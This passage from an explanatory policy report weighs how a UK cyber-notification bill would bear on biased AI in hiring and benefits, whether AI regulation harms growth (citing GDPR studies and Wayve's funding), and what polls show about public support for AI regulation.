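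The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it and table another amendment, which would commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

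If Smith's reading is right, the clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's statement to the BBC that no single country could pass a law on testing. About seven weeks earlier, his government had asked Parliament for power to order foreign developers to run tests. Ministers could reply that a power to step in when essential services are at risk is narrower than a duty to test every frontier model before release, and less likely to drive companies away. That may be true, but a company might prefer a fixed duty to a power that ministers can use when they choose.

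Even on the broadest reading, the clause would do little to protect human rights. The bill is meant to keep services such as health, energy and water running, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The retailer is not an essential service, and when the CV tool rejects too many black applicants, there has been no attack or disruption to report. If an energy company used the same underlying model, officials might test the model for security weaknesses, but they would have no reason to look at how it scored CVs.

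Benefit claimants would gain even less, because the government has promised only to review whether its own services should be covered. If ministers extended the bill to the benefits system, it would help protect claimants' records from hackers, but it would not give claimants an explanation when a fraud model picked them out, or anyone to complain to. Ministers, not an independent body, would also hold most of the powers.

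### Does regulation hold back growth?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights says the government has concentrated on the growth benefits of AI, while taking some important steps on national security. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years and, by the same calculation, the bottom would make it about £120 billion larger.

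If new rules delayed 10% of these gains by one year, the economy would be £1.2 billion to £4.3 billion smaller in the tenth year than without the delay. An oversight body might cost £20 million to £70 million a year, so slow approvals could easily cost more than the regulator. The 10% figure is only an assumption, but the example shows why the list of uses that need prior approval should be short.

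The best evidence that technology rules can deter business comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps arriving had fallen by half. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that young technology companies in the EU raised less venture capital after the law than similar companies in the United States.

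Supporters of an AI Bill should take these careful studies seriously, but the studies do not measure economic growth or the harm that the law prevented. Some of the apps that disappeared may have collected data they had no good reason to hold. The GDPR also applies to almost every app, whereas Alex Sobel of the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants regulation to be proportionate and to target the areas of greatest risk. That difference would matter much less to a vendor of CV tools than to the maker of a party-planning app.

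Self-driving cars provide some evidence on the other side. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set up a system requiring official authorisation before a car may drive itself on British roads. In February 2026 Narayan told the JCHR that Wayve, a British company that makes self-driving software, had just raised $1.5 billion, Europe's largest funding round of the year so far. The prospect of prior approval did not deter these investors, and a clear route to legal use may have attracted them. However, this is a single case, and the approval system was not yet fully running. Wayve also sells abroad, so its investors were not relying only on the British market.

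Regulation could help growth if it made people more willing to use AI. Byrne's committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and Narayan made a similar argument in February. This is plausible because a council that has had to scrap one biased system will probably be slower to buy another. But the effect is much harder to measure than the number of apps in a store. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that broad rules deter some small companies, but does not show that targeted rules on hiring or policing would noticeably slow the economy.

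### What the public wants

Polls consistently find support for regulation. The 89% support for an independent regulator that Lord Holmes cites is not an isolated result:

| Survey | People surveyed | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, published March 2025 | 3,513 UK residents | What would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% chose laws and regulation |
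| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether they would back a law making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% would |
| Same YouGov survey | 2,344 British adults | Whether they would back a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% would |

Samples of this size usually give a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain majorities this large. The questions' wording is a bigger concern. ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and few people will oppose a law that makes companies prove their products are safe. People could choose regulation in the first question without considering its possible drawbacks.

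These polls did not test Reynolds's argument. A pollster could test it by asking whether people would still want compulsory safety tests if the tests delayed new models in Britain by three months. A more useful question for the JCHR's plan would be whether employers should have to test recruitment software for bias even if that raised its price.
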